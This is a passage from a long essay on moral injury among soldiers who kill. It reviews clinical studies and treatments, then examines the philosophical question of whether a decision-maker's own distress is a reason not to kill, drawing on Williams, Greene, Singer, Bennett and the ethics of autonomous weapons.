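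PTSD, by contrast, is an illness that clinicians have traditionally explained in terms of fear. The British clinicians said that patients with fear-based trauma tend to believe that they are vulnerable and the world is dangerous, whereas morally injured patients believe that they are worthless or that other people cannot be trusted. The difference affects treatment. Someone who panics at loud noises can learn that the danger has passed by hearing them safely many times. A veteran who killed a child cannot learn anything comparable, because the child is still dead. O'Brien, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a Group Psychotherapy for Combat Veterans With Moral Injury*, find little evidence or theory that guilt and shame fade with repeated exposure to reminders.

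Moral injury and PTSD are hard to separate in practice. Like people with PTSD, morally injured patients have intrusive memories, avoid reminders and feel numb. PTSD is also no longer defined purely as a disorder of fear. When the American Psychiatric Association revised its diagnostic manual, the DSM, in 2013, it dropped the requirement that the person had reacted to the event with fear, helplessness or horror, and added persistent guilt and shame to the possible symptoms.

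In 2025 the Association widened the manual's category "religious or spiritual problem" to include moral problems. The category belongs to a section for concerns that a clinician may need to address but that are not mental disorders, so moral injury is still not a diagnosis. O'Brien and colleagues write that the concept seems solid until it is examined closely, and they report no agreement on whether it is a separate syndrome, a subtype of PTSD or neither.

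### How many soldiers report killing

Estimates of how many soldiers kill depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how they word the question. *Association of Combat Experiences With Suicide Attempts Among Active-Duty US Service Members* (LeardMann, Matsuno and colleagues, 2021) surveyed people from every branch of the US military, including many whose jobs rarely involve fighting. Charles Hoge and colleagues (2004) surveyed combat infantry units. *The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms* (Maguen, Lucenko and colleagues, 2010) cites Hoge's figures and adds its own, from soldiers the Army screened at one large medical facility after they returned from Iraq. The figure for Vietnam comes from UCSF's *Killing in war associated with PTSD and behavioral and adjustment problems* (2009).

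| Who answered | Killed a combatant | Killed a noncombatant |
|---|---|---|
| US combat infantry back from Iraq (Hoge and colleagues) | 48–65% | 14–28% |
| US personnel of all branches deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan (LeardMann and colleagues) | 12% | 2.5% |

| Who answered | Killed anyone |
|---|---|
| US soldiers back from Iraq, one Army facility (Maguen and colleagues) | 40% |
| US veterans who served in Vietnam (UCSF) | 47% |

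LeardMann and colleagues asked whether people had been "directly responsible" for a death. The screening at the Army facility also counted soldiers who had "reason to believe" that others had died through their actions, which could include someone who radioed for artillery and never saw where it landed. All these figures are self-reported, and some soldiers don't report killing, while others cannot know whose bullet hit.

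Hoge and colleagues also found that 77 to 87 per cent of the infantry had shot or directed fire at the enemy. This is several times S.L.A. Marshall's discredited estimate, although Marshall wrote about single actions in an earlier war and Hoge asked about whole deployments.

### What Maguen and her colleagues found

The Vietnam figures come from a US government survey of the mid to late 1980s, at least a decade after the men had served. *The impact of killing in war on mental health symptoms* (Maguen, Metzler and colleagues, 2009) used the answers of 1,200 men. Those who had killed, or believed they had, reported more PTSD symptoms, more violent behaviour, more dissociation (feeling cut off from one's own thoughts or emotions) and more trouble with work, relationships, the law and drink or drugs.

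Men who had killed had usually seen more fighting too, so the researchers adjusted for general combat experience and demographic differences. They did this in a smaller group of 259 men who had also had clinical interviews. Killing was still associated with PTSD symptoms, dissociation, violent behaviour and poor functioning. Maguen told UCSF that she was surprised how much the effects of combat "faded in comparison".

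The Iraq study gives a different impression. Maguen and colleagues analysed the screening records of 2,797 soldiers, who had answered questions between three and six months after coming home. They measured combat exposure by asking whether a soldier had been wounded, had seen dead bodies and had seen anyone killed. They then estimated how closely killing and combat exposure each went with symptoms when they allowed for the other, and for age, sex, education, ethnicity and marital status:

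| Outcome | Killing | Combat exposure | Variation explained by all factors together |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD symptoms | 0.07 | 0.26 | 9% |
| Depression symptoms | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.14 | 4% |
| Alcohol problems | 0.07 | 0.10 | 10% |
| Anger | 0.10 | 0.12 | 5% |

These coefficients are standardised, so 0.10 means that a difference of one standard deviation in killing goes with a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation in anger. On the anger scale, which ran from 0 to 56, this meant that soldiers who had killed scored about two points higher than otherwise similar soldiers who had not.

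Killing clearly mattered more than combat for only one outcome, relationship problems. The odds of having them were 1.47 times as high among soldiers who had killed as among those who had not, while combat exposure made no significant difference. At that ratio, if 30 per cent of the soldiers who had not killed had such problems, about 39 per cent of those who had killed would have them.

Among the soldiers who served in Iraq, killing was weakly linked to worse mental health, and its link to PTSD was much weaker than the link between combat and PTSD. Maguen's remark about combat fading in comparison therefore does not apply to them. The two studies' results may differ because the Vietnam veterans had had far longer to develop problems, or because the researchers measured both combat and symptoms differently.

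UCSF (2012) reports that Vietnam veterans with more experience of killing were twice as likely to have had suicidal thoughts as those with little or none. The underlying study, *Killing in Combat May Be Independently Associated with Suicidal Ideation* (Maguen, Metzler and colleagues, 2012), took account of PTSD, depression and substance use disorders. However, *Killing in combat, mental health symptoms, and suicidal ideation* (2011) reports that symptoms of PTSD and depression connected killing with suicidal thinking among 2,854 soldiers back from Iraq. Only 2.8 per cent of those soldiers reported suicidal thoughts, which left few cases to analyse.

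LeardMann and colleagues used medical records of suicide attempts. Of the 1,467 people who said they had been responsible for a noncombatant's death, 14 later attempted suicide, or about 1 in 105, compared with about 1 in 255 of everyone else. After the researchers adjusted for background and mental health at enrolment, this group's rate of attempts was 1.81 times that of others, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 1.04 to 3.16. People who had killed a combatant had a rate 1.38 times that of others, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference. The researchers did not report separate figures for people who had killed only combatants or for those who had killed both combatants and noncombatants.

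### Separating killing from danger and loss

People who kill in war have usually also been in danger, and many have lost friends. LeardMann and colleagues tested each combat experience in a separate model, so their figure for killing noncombatants includes any harm from the ambushes and deaths that often went with it. Being attacked or ambushed was itself linked to a suicide attempt rate 1.55 times as high.

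O'Brien and colleagues add that grief can lead to killing. Veterans of Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan have described how anger over dead comrades drove them to excessive violence. If a soldier shoots a prisoner the day after his friend dies, his distress years later may come from grief, guilt or both. Researchers who survey him about whether he has killed will attribute all of it to the killing.

In the Iraq study, killing had a correlation of 0.21 with PTSD symptoms, but its coefficient was only 0.07 once the other factors were included. Three yes-or-no questions are a crude measure of combat, and these did not cover coming under fire or losing a friend. Better questions might have reduced the figure further. But adjusting for the existing questions could also have reduced it too much. A soldier who kills someone at close range usually sees the person die, and would have to answer yes to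 having seen someone killed. Adjusting for that answer removes part of what the killing itself may have done.

An older study also suggests that killing matters apart from the horrors around it. According to Maguen and colleagues, Alan Fontana and Robert Rosenheck's 1999 study of Vietnam veterans found that involvement in atrocities no longer predicted PTSD symptoms once killing was removed from the definition of an atrocity. But all these studies rely on people's memories, and someone who is already depressed may be quicker to believe that they caused a death. The samples also leave out people who died before the survey or refused to take part. Soldiers who kill may have differed from the rest beforehand, for example by being more easily angered, and researchers can't randomly assign soldiers to kill to find out.

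### People who kill without being in danger

One way around the problem is to study people who cause deaths while in no danger themselves. If they suffer as soldiers do, fear for their own lives cannot be the reason.

US drone crews are the main military example, since they can fire a missile in Afghanistan from a base in Nevada and drive home after the shift. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. They found similar rates of mental health diagnoses in the two groups after adjusting for differences such as age and previous deployments. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3 per cent reported enough symptoms to meet the criteria for PTSD, compared with the 10 to 18 per cent they cite for troops returning from deployment.

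Drone crews therefore seem to be better off than ground troops, though they are still affected. But these figures cover all crew members, including any who never fired a weapon, so they provide little evidence about the effects of killing. Aircrew also have a reason to hide symptoms, because a diagnosis can stop them from flying.

The evidence on executions is thinner. In 2022 the US broadcaster NPR interviewed 26 people who had worked on more than 200 executions between them. Most described serious effects on their mental or physical health, and only one said the government had offered any psychological support. Their accounts show that killing can harm the people who carry it out even when a court has ordered it and the condemned person poses no threat. The interviews don't establish how common such harm is, because people who felt fine about the work may have had less reason to talk to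 a reporter.

Doctors who help patients die differ from both groups because the patient has asked them to. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues (1998) interviewed 38 US cancer specialists who had taken part in euthanasia or assisted suicide. About half took comfort from having helped, about a quarter regretted it, and 40 per cent feared prosecution. Their unease may have had as much to do with the law as with the death, since nearly all of the country still banned both practices. Still, most of these doctors, who acted with the patient's consent and wanted to relieve suffering, did not report regret. This suggests that what a killing means to the person who does it matters more than the fact of having caused a death.

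### Those who suffer little

Most people who go through a potentially morally injurious event do not become ill. Griffin, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *The role of measurement in moral injury care*, studied 645 US combat veterans, healthcare workers and first responders who had all described such an event. Some had done something they thought wrong, while others had failed to act or had only watched. About 75 per cent had minimal symptoms, 20 per cent moderate and 5 per cent severe. In the moderate group, the questionnaire items that troubled people most were guilt and the thought that they should have been able to do more.

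Of the 33 people with severe symptoms, 30 also scored above the normal range for PTSD or depression. Moral injury may therefore largely be another name for those conditions, at least among the worst affected. It badly affects few people, but it is linked to suicidal thoughts. *Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt*, a survey of the same three occupations, found that 65.8 per cent of people who screened positive for moral injury had thought about suicide in the previous two weeks, compared with 8.8 per cent of the rest.

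Veterans as a whole also do better than the research on killing might suggest. *The National Health and Resilience in Veterans Study* (Fogle, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about 8 per cent of US veterans have ever had PTSD. Most of those veterans never served in a war zone, so the figure is not direct evidence about people who have killed.

Not everyone who is disturbed by a killing feels guilty. Levy and Gross interviewed 13 Israeli veterans, all political or social activists who had served in combat units among Palestinian civilians. The interviewers did not mention moral injury and asked open questions, such as whether the veterans would have done anything differently. Six held themselves or their own side responsible for what had happened. They tended to feel guilt and shame, and to go into education, volunteering or work that helped victims. Four blamed the enemy for fighting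 from among civilians and leaving soldiers no choice. They felt anger, frustration and sometimes pride, and they campaigned to defend what the army had done. The other three alternated between these two positions.

The veterans had done similar work, searching houses, guarding checkpoints and fighting armed opponents. What they felt seems to have depended heavily on whom they blamed. But a veteran might also blame the enemy because he is already angry. We also cannot tell from 13 activists who recruited one another how common either reaction is. Veterans who felt little, or who were too ashamed to leave the house, would not have become activists.

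Some soldiers enjoy killing at the time and are later troubled that they did. A questionnaire that Maguen's group developed from discussions with veterans includes the statement "It bothers me that I felt a rush when I killed." Feeling no distress during the act is therefore a poor guide to how someone will feel in ten years. UCSF's *Killing in War Leaves Veterans with Lasting Psychological Scars, Study Finds* (2016) reports Maguen's view that the harm can last for decades. The British clinicians thought that it sometimes began only after soldiers had left the army and had to judge their actions by civilian standards.

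### Treating guilt over killing

Standard treatments for PTSD help many veterans only partly. Burkman and colleagues cite an analysis in which 60 to 72 per cent of combat veterans still met the criteria for PTSD after treatment. Therapists often avoid the subject of killing because they fear their own reactions or feel untrained, and veterans avoid it because they expect a civilian therapist to judge them.

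Maguen and her colleagues developed a treatment called Impact of Killing for veterans who have usually already had some therapy for trauma. It has ten weekly sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. The therapist begins by going through a questionnaire about killing with the veteran, partly so that the veteran doesn't have to raise the subject. The therapist then describes how other veterans have reacted. The next sessions examine beliefs such as "I deserve to suffer for killing" and the behaviour that sustains these beliefs. From the fifth session, the therapist and veteran work on acceptance and forgiveness.

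Many veterans at first reject forgiving themselves, because they think it means excusing what they did or believe only God or the victim can forgive. The therapist doesn't impose a definition. The veteran writes a letter to someone they killed, harmed or failed to save, stating the wrong and its effects and asking for forgiveness. They may also write to the person they were before the war. In the last sessions, the veteran plans how to make amends. The victim is usually dead or impossible to trace, so this may mean volunteering, spending more time with family or living by values that the killing violated.

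A pilot trial with 33 veterans compared an earlier, shorter version of the treatment with a waiting list. The treated veterans improved more in PTSD and general psychiatric symptoms, and were more likely to confide in people they loved. But a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, since people on it get no attention from a therapist.

Maguen, Gloria and colleagues (2026), in *Psychotherapy for Impact of Killing During War*, therefore ran a harder test. They randomly assigned 100 veterans, 98 of them men, to Impact of Killing or to present-centred therapy, which helps people solve current problems without going back over the past. One main outcome was how far symptoms disrupt work, social life and family life. Both groups improved on this, and the Impact of Killing group improved by about half a standard deviation more. The groups did not differ significantly on the other main outcome,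 a broader measure of quality of life. The Impact of Killing group also did better on PTSD and moral injury symptoms, and Angelo reports that the PTSD results held six months later.

These results are encouraging for a condition with few proven treatments. But the trial excluded people with recent suicidal behaviour or moderate or severe alcohol or drug problems, which are among the harms that most worry people who study killing. It also included veterans who had killed no one but felt responsible for a death, such as medics who could not save someone.

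The treatment takes a middle position in a dispute about guilt. Cognitive processing therapy, a standard PTSD treatment, asks patients to identify mistaken beliefs about blame and replace them with more accurate ones. O'Brien and colleagues argue that this works best for victims, such as survivors of sexual assault who blame themselves for what someone else did. A soldier who says "I killed him" may be right. Military training also teaches soldiers that they are responsible for even the unintended consequences of their actions. Veterans in an earlier therapy group that O'Brien ran rejected the idea of giving up their sense of blame. O'Brien and colleagues think guilt in such cases may be a sign of an intact conscience.

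There is also a good argument for correcting guilt. People judge past decisions by what they found out later, and a therapist can help them see what they knew at the time. A medic who could not have saved a friend gains nothing from believing otherwise. A therapist who accepts guilt too readily could leave a patient suffering because of a mistake in reasoning.

Burkman and colleagues both challenge beliefs that look distorted and treat "appropriate guilt" as something to acknowledge and act on. A therapist must therefore decide which beliefs are distorted, but cannot tell from psychology alone whether a person who killed justifiably deserves to feel guilty. The 2026 trial compared whole treatments, so it did not show whether the veterans improved because they changed their beliefs, accepted their guilt or made amends.

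Patients don't always want relief either. One of the British clinicians said that for some, shame is a way of honouring the memory of what happened, and changing how they saw the event would seem disrespectful. A therapist treating the officer could fairly question the thought "I should have known they were a couple", since nobody in the operations room knew. But the thought "I gave the order that killed them" is true, so the therapist would have to help the officer live with it.

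## Whether the decider's own distress is a reason not to kill

An officer who expects a strike to haunt them has to decide, before giving the order, whether that expectation is a reason to hold back or something a responsible person ought to ignore. Philosophers often approach the problem through a case Bernard Williams invented for his half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). The book is a debate about utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that leads to the most welfare overall.

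Jim, on a botanical expedition, walks into the square of a small South American town and finds twenty captives tied up against a wall. Soldiers have picked them at random and are about to shoot them to discourage protest. Because Jim is an honoured foreign guest, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one captive himself. If he accepts, the other nineteen will go free. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim cannot overpower the soldiers, and the captives are begging him to accept.

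The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, so accepting the offer saves nineteen people without causing an extra death. Jim is still horrified at the idea of shooting him. His horror might matter because it is bad for him, because it gives him information about the act, or because he would be the one doing the killing. How we should judge a killer who feels nothing depends on which of these is right.

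### Distress as one more harm

A utilitarian can count Jim's later misery as a loss of welfare. Suppose each captive has 30 years left to live, and shooting one of them would spoil half of what is good in Jim's remaining 40 years. The other nineteen captives could lose 19 × 30 = 570 years of life, and Jim the equivalent of 20. His distress weighs about 3.5 per cent as much as their deaths. Even if the shooting ruined his life completely, the figure would be 7 per cent. These figures overstate the difference shooting makes to him, since he would probably suffer after refusing too. Williams imagines the relatives of the dead telling him, truthfully, "You could have prevented it".

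If distress is counted this way, it can decide only cases where the other considerations are nearly balanced. For example, if a strike tonight would achieve little more than a strike tomorrow, the officer's likely suffering might outweigh the benefit of striking tonight.

Williams argues that a strict utilitarian should go further and give Jim's bad feelings no weight. If shooting is the best act before anyone counts those feelings, then by utilitarian standards Jim would have done nothing wrong, and his guilt would rest on a mistake. Williams compares him to the members of a prejudiced majority who cannot bear the sight of a harmless minority. If their discomfort counts whatever its source, enough of it could justify removing the minority. To avoid that result, a utilitarian has to disregard feelings based on beliefs that utilitarians reject, and that includes Jim's guilt.

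This isn't a reason to ignore all of Jim's distress. He could fully believe he had done right and still have nightmares about the man's face, and those nightmares wouldn't rest on a moral mistake. A utilitarian could also insist that suffering hurts just as much when it comes from a false belief, but then the majority's discomfort would count again too. Either way, Jim's distress has little or no weight.

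If a killer's distress matters only because it is bad for him, it is better that he not feel any. Suppose the captain will let either Jim or a second visitor, who feels nothing about killing, do the shooting. The same man dies and the same nineteen go free either way, but Jim keeps his 20 years if the other visitor shoots. A machine would do equally well. A utilitarian could still prefer people to be like Jim, because someone who hates killing is less likely to kill when there is no one to save. But that makes his distress valuable for its effect on his other decisions, and a machine that reliably refused to kill in those cases would be just as good.

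### Sending machines to spare soldiers

Some writers on military robots have taken up this reasoning. They start from the "principle of unnecessary risk", which the philosopher Bradley Strawser proposed in *Moral Predators* (2010). Under this principle, someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must, other things being equal, choose a means that does not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The means must also not violate the demands of justice or make the world worse.

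Strawser was defending remotely piloted aircraft, which he described as continuing "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe" (quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2014). Pilots on the ground are safe from enemy fire, but they still kill people. To extend his principle to autonomous weapons, one has to argue that psychological harm is a risk commanders must avoid, and that soldiers avoid it only if the machine makes the choice.

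The first of these additions is reasonable, because killing is linked to suicidal thinking. Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who writes about military technology, comes close to making the second in *Army of None* (2018). *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander 2025) quotes him as saying that if autonomous weapons bore the burden of killing, "fewer soldiers would presumably suffer from moral injury". He says this would be better from a purely utilitarian standpoint, but he isn't satisfied with that standpoint and thinks someone ought to bear the moral burden of war.

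Jonathan Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts that autonomous weapons would spare soldiers from moral injury. He points out that commanders feel responsible for what their troops do out of their sight, and that bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots and sometimes held funerals for them. People who work that closely with a machine may feel partly responsible for its killings. They might even suffer more because they could not control the machine. Alexander acknowledges that this is a hypothesis, and grieving for a robot is quite different from feeling guilty about its victims. But the belief that autonomous weapons would prevent moral injury is also untested. The nearest evidence is inconclusive because it comes from drone crews, who choose their targets themselves.

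Even if the machines did spare soldiers, a few more deaths of the wrong people could outweigh the benefit. Suppose machines replace 100 operators who would each have gone through a morally injurious event. Griffin and colleagues found severe symptoms in 5% of people who had been through one, so at that rate 5 of the operators would have developed them. If each of those 5 would have lost half the value of 40 years, the machines save the equivalent of 100 years of life. Four extra deaths of civilians with 30 years left would more than cancel that gain, ignoring the operators with milder symptoms.

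Adding up years like this also ignores who bears the risk. Soldiers, unlike civilians, have usually accepted some danger. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) reject the usual consequentialist defence of such weapons and argue that killer robots are permissible if they redistribute risk fairly. On that view, it would be wrong for an army to use machines that spare its soldiers nightmares but make bystanders less safe. Strawser's proviso about justice supports the same conclusion.

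Soldiers may also need practice at hard decisions to stay good at them. In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar ask whether armed forces are obliged to replace soldiers with machines to prevent moral injury. They regard moral injury as a deterioration of character, but "moral deskilling", the loss of moral abilities that people no longer use, is also one. Replacing soldiers could therefore increase moral deskilling even if it reduced moral injury.

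Sparing soldiers distress would count in favour of using a machine if the machine were at least as good as people at attacking only the right targets and imposed no unfair risk on anyone else. Preventing distress cannot make up for a machine that is worse than people at choosing targets.

### What the squeamishness argument assumes

Someone who wants Jim to shoot may tell him that it would be self-indulgent to let nineteen people die because he is squeamish. Williams admits that this is a powerful thing to say, but he thinks it gives Jim no new reason to shoot. Jim's horror expresses his thought that it would be wrong to fire, so he does not regard it as an unpleasant side effect, like ringing in his ears from the gun. If he agrees to weigh it as merely an unpleasant experience, he is already looking at the matter as a utilitarian and has stopped asking whether that thought is true.

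Williams seems right, but he has shown only that Jim's critics must deal with the thought behind the feeling, and that thought may be mistaken.

### Distress as evidence

Some philosophers think that a feeling like Jim's can be a reason to believe the thought that goes with it. Christine Tappolet, in *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), argues that emotions are a kind of perception. Fear presents a snarling dog as something to be feared, much as sight presents it as brown. Perceptions can persist after we know they are wrong. Two lines that we know are equal can still look unequal, and a person can still fear a spider they know is harmless. But we are normally entitled to believe what we see unless we have reason to doubt it, and Tappolet thinks the same is true of emotions. Sabine Roeser, in *Moral Emotions and Intuitions* (2011), also holds that emotions can give us moral knowledge and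 rejects a sharp contrast between emotion and reason. If they are right, Jim's horror is some evidence that he ought not to shoot.

Michael Brady objects in *Emotional Insight* (2013) that we ask people to justify their emotions in a way that we don't ask them to justify what they see. "I can see it" is a good answer to "How do you know the dog is brown?", but "I'm horrified" is a poor answer to "What is wrong with shooting the captive?" Jim would have to mention that the man is innocent and defenceless, and once he has noticed those facts, his horror seems to supply no further evidence. Brady thinks emotions are useful because they keep our attention on something until we understand it, which is close to what Charlie Kurth says about anxiety.

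Even if Jim's horror were a kind of evidence, he could learn little from it. A feeling helps to distinguish right acts from wrong ones only if people have it more often about the wrong ones, and any decent person would be horrified at having to shoot a bound man, whether or not it was right.

Distress should carry more weight when it is out of character, or when something about this particular killing has caused it. Nobody knows how often people feel distress before wrongful and justified killings, but invented numbers can show the difference. Suppose people like Jim feel horror before 95 per cent of wrongful killings and 90 per cent of justified ones. If Jim begins by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the shooting is wrong, his horror should raise that only to about 51 per cent. Now suppose an experienced officer who usually stays calm feels sick before 40 per cent of wrongful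 strikes and 10 per cent of justified ones. If that officer also begins at 50 per cent, feeling sick should raise the chance to 80 per cent.

### Greene and Singer's debunking argument

Joshua Greene and Peter Singer think we should distrust reactions like Jim's because of where they come from. Singer argues in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) that our ancestors lived in small groups and could only hurt one another at close range, for example by hitting or strangling. They evolved strong emotional reactions to that kind of violence, but not to throwing a switch that kills someone out of reach, because nobody could do that. Singer argues that how long a method of killing has been available makes no moral difference, so we should not trust a reaction that depends on it.

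In a 2009 study by Greene and his colleagues, about 31 per cent of people approved of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, while about 63 per cent approved of dropping him through a trapdoor with a distant switch, though in both cases his death saves the same five people. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene compares emotional reactions to a camera's automatic settings, which work well in ordinary conditions but badly in unusual ones. He recommends deliberate reasoning for unfamiliar problems, and thinks it will usually favour whatever has the best consequences.

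Selim Berker replies in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that Greene's argument depends mainly on a moral judgment rather than on the experiments. The experiments show that people react to the use of muscle power. To conclude that people are reacting to something irrelevant, Greene has to judge that muscle power makes no moral difference. That judgment is a moral intuition like the ones he distrusts, and brain scans and surveys can't establish it. Evolution presumably also gave us our concern for other people's welfare, which utilitarians don't want to discard.

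Berker is right about the structure of the argument, but most people would share Greene's judgement about muscle power, so Greene and Singer's argument still gives Jim a useful test. He can imagine that the rifle is fixed to a stand and that he only has to press a button in the next room to fire it. If most of his reluctance disappears, it was largely about the feel of killing someone at close range, and he should discount it. Some may remain because he would still be killing an innocent man at a murderer's invitation, and the debunking argument gives him no reason to discount that part.

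Greene and Singer's argument for dismissing horror at killing up close, which rests on how that feeling evolved, is also a reason to distrust calm about killing from a distance. If people evolved no alarm at distant killing, an officer's calm before a drone strike is not evidence that the strike is justified.

### Integrity

Williams's main criticism of utilitarianism does not require feelings to be accurate. In a note to a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, reprinted in *Moral Luck* (1981), he contrasts moral feeling with sense-perception. Someone who wants objective knowledge tries to set aside whatever is peculiar to their own view of the world. Williams thinks moral thought can't aim at this, because it has to help a particular human being live in the world.

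In the 1973 book, Williams objects to the way utilitarians assign responsibility. They hold Jim responsible for the twenty deaths if he refuses, because he knew they would follow. Williams agrees that the deaths would be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but denies that Jim would have made them happen. His refusal would only leave Pedro and the captain free to carry out their own plans. Williams says the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

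Williams then considers what utilitarians ask of someone with deep commitments. Jim may have built his life around his hatred of killing. Utilitarians would count the satisfaction he gets from living by this commitment as one item in the total, and expect him to drop the commitment whenever other people's plans change the sums. Williams thinks nobody can treat a real commitment like that. A person who tried would only be converting everyone's desires into the best available decision, and his actions would no longer express what he cared about. Williams therefore calls utilitarianism an attack on integrity, in the literal sense of being whole.

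Williams nevertheless says that the utilitarian is "probably right" that Jim should not refuse. He disagrees with the utilitarian about George, another of his examples. George is an unemployed chemist with a family to support, and he opposes chemical and biological weapons. A colleague offers him a job researching them and points out that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will do the work more eagerly. Williams thinks George would be right to turn it down.

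He complains that utilitarians find the answer to Jim's case obvious and never ask what Jim's horror is about. He suggests that Jim consider how far his objection to killing people is just an objection to their being killed. If that is all it is, saving nineteen people answers it completely. If Jim also objects to being a killer, saving them doesn't fully answer it, and he may have something to come to terms with afterwards even if he was right to shoot.

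### The charge of moral self-indulgence

Critics of Williams say that a person who refuses to shoot puts their own innocence before other people's lives. Williams quotes the philosopher Jonathan Glover's phrase for this, "a possessive attitude towards his own virtue".

Williams's answer depends on what the person is thinking about. A generous man thinks about someone who needs help, while a self-indulgent one thinks about his own generosity and enjoys the idea of displaying it. Williams compares a man who acts out of love for Isolde with one who acts out of concern for his image of himself as a great Tristan. Jim would be self-indulgent if he refused in order to keep thinking of himself as someone who doesn't kill, but not if he refused because he could not bring himself to shoot the man in front of him. Utilitarians can be self-indulgent too, if they care more about being the sort of person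 who helps than about the people they help.

Jim might say, "If they must die, at least it won't be through me." Williams argues that a person could say this out of fear of being tainted, out of pride, or out of horror at what would happen to the victim, and only some of these motives are suspect. So the words don't show what Jim's motive is, even though they sound like a thought about himself.

This is a good answer to an accusation about Jim's motives. But the relatives of the nineteen could accept that he was thinking only of the man in front of him and still complain that he gave the nineteen lives too little weight. Williams's distinction doesn't answer that complaint, which is presumably part of why Williams thinks Jim should probably shoot.

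Williams also argues that utilitarians generally want there to be people who hate killing, since such people make the world safer, but someone who hates killing can't switch the feeling off whenever killing would do more good. He concludes that if we want such people, we must accept that they will sometimes make the wrong choice by utilitarian standards. Many utilitarians accept this. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), Peter Railton describes a person who acts from love or conviction without calculating, but who would try to change if those dispositions did more harm than good. Williams thinks that when a utilitarian separates the right act from good character this far, calling the act wrong means little. Still, Railton's account shows that a utilitarian can see value in Jim's horror, rather than counting it only as an unpleasant experience.

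None of this applies directly to a machine, which has no convictions that it would have to betray to follow a calculation. Williams's argument concerns what we may ask of a person, so it could even support sending a machine to do something that would violate a soldier's deepest commitments. Using it against autonomous weapons would require the further premise that every killing ought to have a person in Jim's position. Scharre believes something like this, but it does not follow from Williams's point about integrity.

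### Huckleberry Finn and Himmler

Jim's example assumes that we know who will live and who will die. People deciding whether to trust their feelings often don't know this, and they often don't know whether their principles are any good. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) compares two people with very bad principles, one who gave in to his sympathies and one who overrode them.

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck is helping Jim, a slave, escape from his owner, Miss Watson. Huck grew up in Missouri believing that slaves are property, so his conscience tells him he is robbing her. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, who calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two men hunting for slaves ask who is on the raft, Huck finds he can't betray Jim and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels that he has been weak and wicked, because every reason he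 could think of favored turning Jim in.

The other case is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. On 4 October 1943, he told SS generals in Posen that most of them knew what it was like to see a thousand bodies lying together. He said that to have endured this and "to have remained decent" had made them tough (as translated in *Himmler's Posen speech*). Bennett thinks Himmler felt real sympathy and believed he had a duty to override it. According to Felix Kersten, his masseur and physician, Himmler called the killing of the Jews a great burden and suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions.

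It isn't clear that Himmler felt much for his victims. Historians have found Kersten's memoirs unreliable on other matters, and in the same speech Himmler said that he cared whether 10,000 Russian women collapsed while digging an anti-tank ditch only because he wanted the ditch finished. The remarks Bennett quotes are largely about the killers. Himmler wanted them neither to become "heartless ruffians" nor to have nervous breakdowns. Men who worried about their own decency while murdering people were far more clearly morally self-indulgent than Jim would be if he refused. Their case also shows that protecting killers from distress is not always a good aim, since making wrongful killing easier to bear may only help it continue.

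Himmler used a version of the squeamishness argument too. In the translation published by GHDI, *Excerpt from Himmler’s Speech to the SS-Gruppenführer at Posen*, he imagines a man who says he can't make women and children dig a ditch because it would kill them. Himmler answers that German soldiers will die without the ditch, so the man is murdering his own people. Himmler counted only German lives, whereas a utilitarian would also count the women and children and reject his conclusion. But a man who had accepted Himmler's principle would have found nothing wrong with the calculation, and only his distress could have suggested to him that it left people out.

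Distress seems most valuable as evidence here, because it can draw attention to people whom a principle or a calculation has left out. Jim can learn less from his horror, because the calculation in his case already includes everyone, even the man he would shoot. The officer's unease is more like the distress of the man at the ditch, because nobody had yet identified the two adults in the back room.

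Sympathy is also selective. In a passage reproduced by The History Place, Himmler mocked ordinary Germans who supported getting rid of the Jews but each wanted an exception for one "decent" Jew they knew. Huck is a little like them, because he saves his friend but never concludes that slavery is wrong. He decides to give up on morality and do whatever is easiest at the time, which works only because he happens to be kind. Bennett thinks people need principles for the times when they are too angry, depressed or selfish to feel sympathy.

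Philosophers disagree about whether Huck's choice was rational. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) attributes to Bennett the view that a victory of sympathy over morality, even a welcome one, is a victory of irrationality over reason. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck has come to see his friend as a person, and so responds to a good reason without being able to state it. James Montmarquet denies that Huck deserves praise, because Huck doesn't believe he is doing right, but *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) defends Huck. Arpaly's reading fits the idea that we can feel what matters before we can put it into words. But Huck could not have known from the feeling alone that his principles, rather than the feeling, were mistaken.

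Bennett says that we should use our sympathies to check our principles, without giving them "a blank cheque". He thinks a mother whose sick child screams at the sight of the doctor should hand the child over, and that it was right to fight for the Allies in the Second World War, even though some of what happened would have made a sympathetic person want to stop. On this view, people should neither always obey their distress nor always suppress it, and they have to ask what it is about. The view doesn't include a rule for when to give way.

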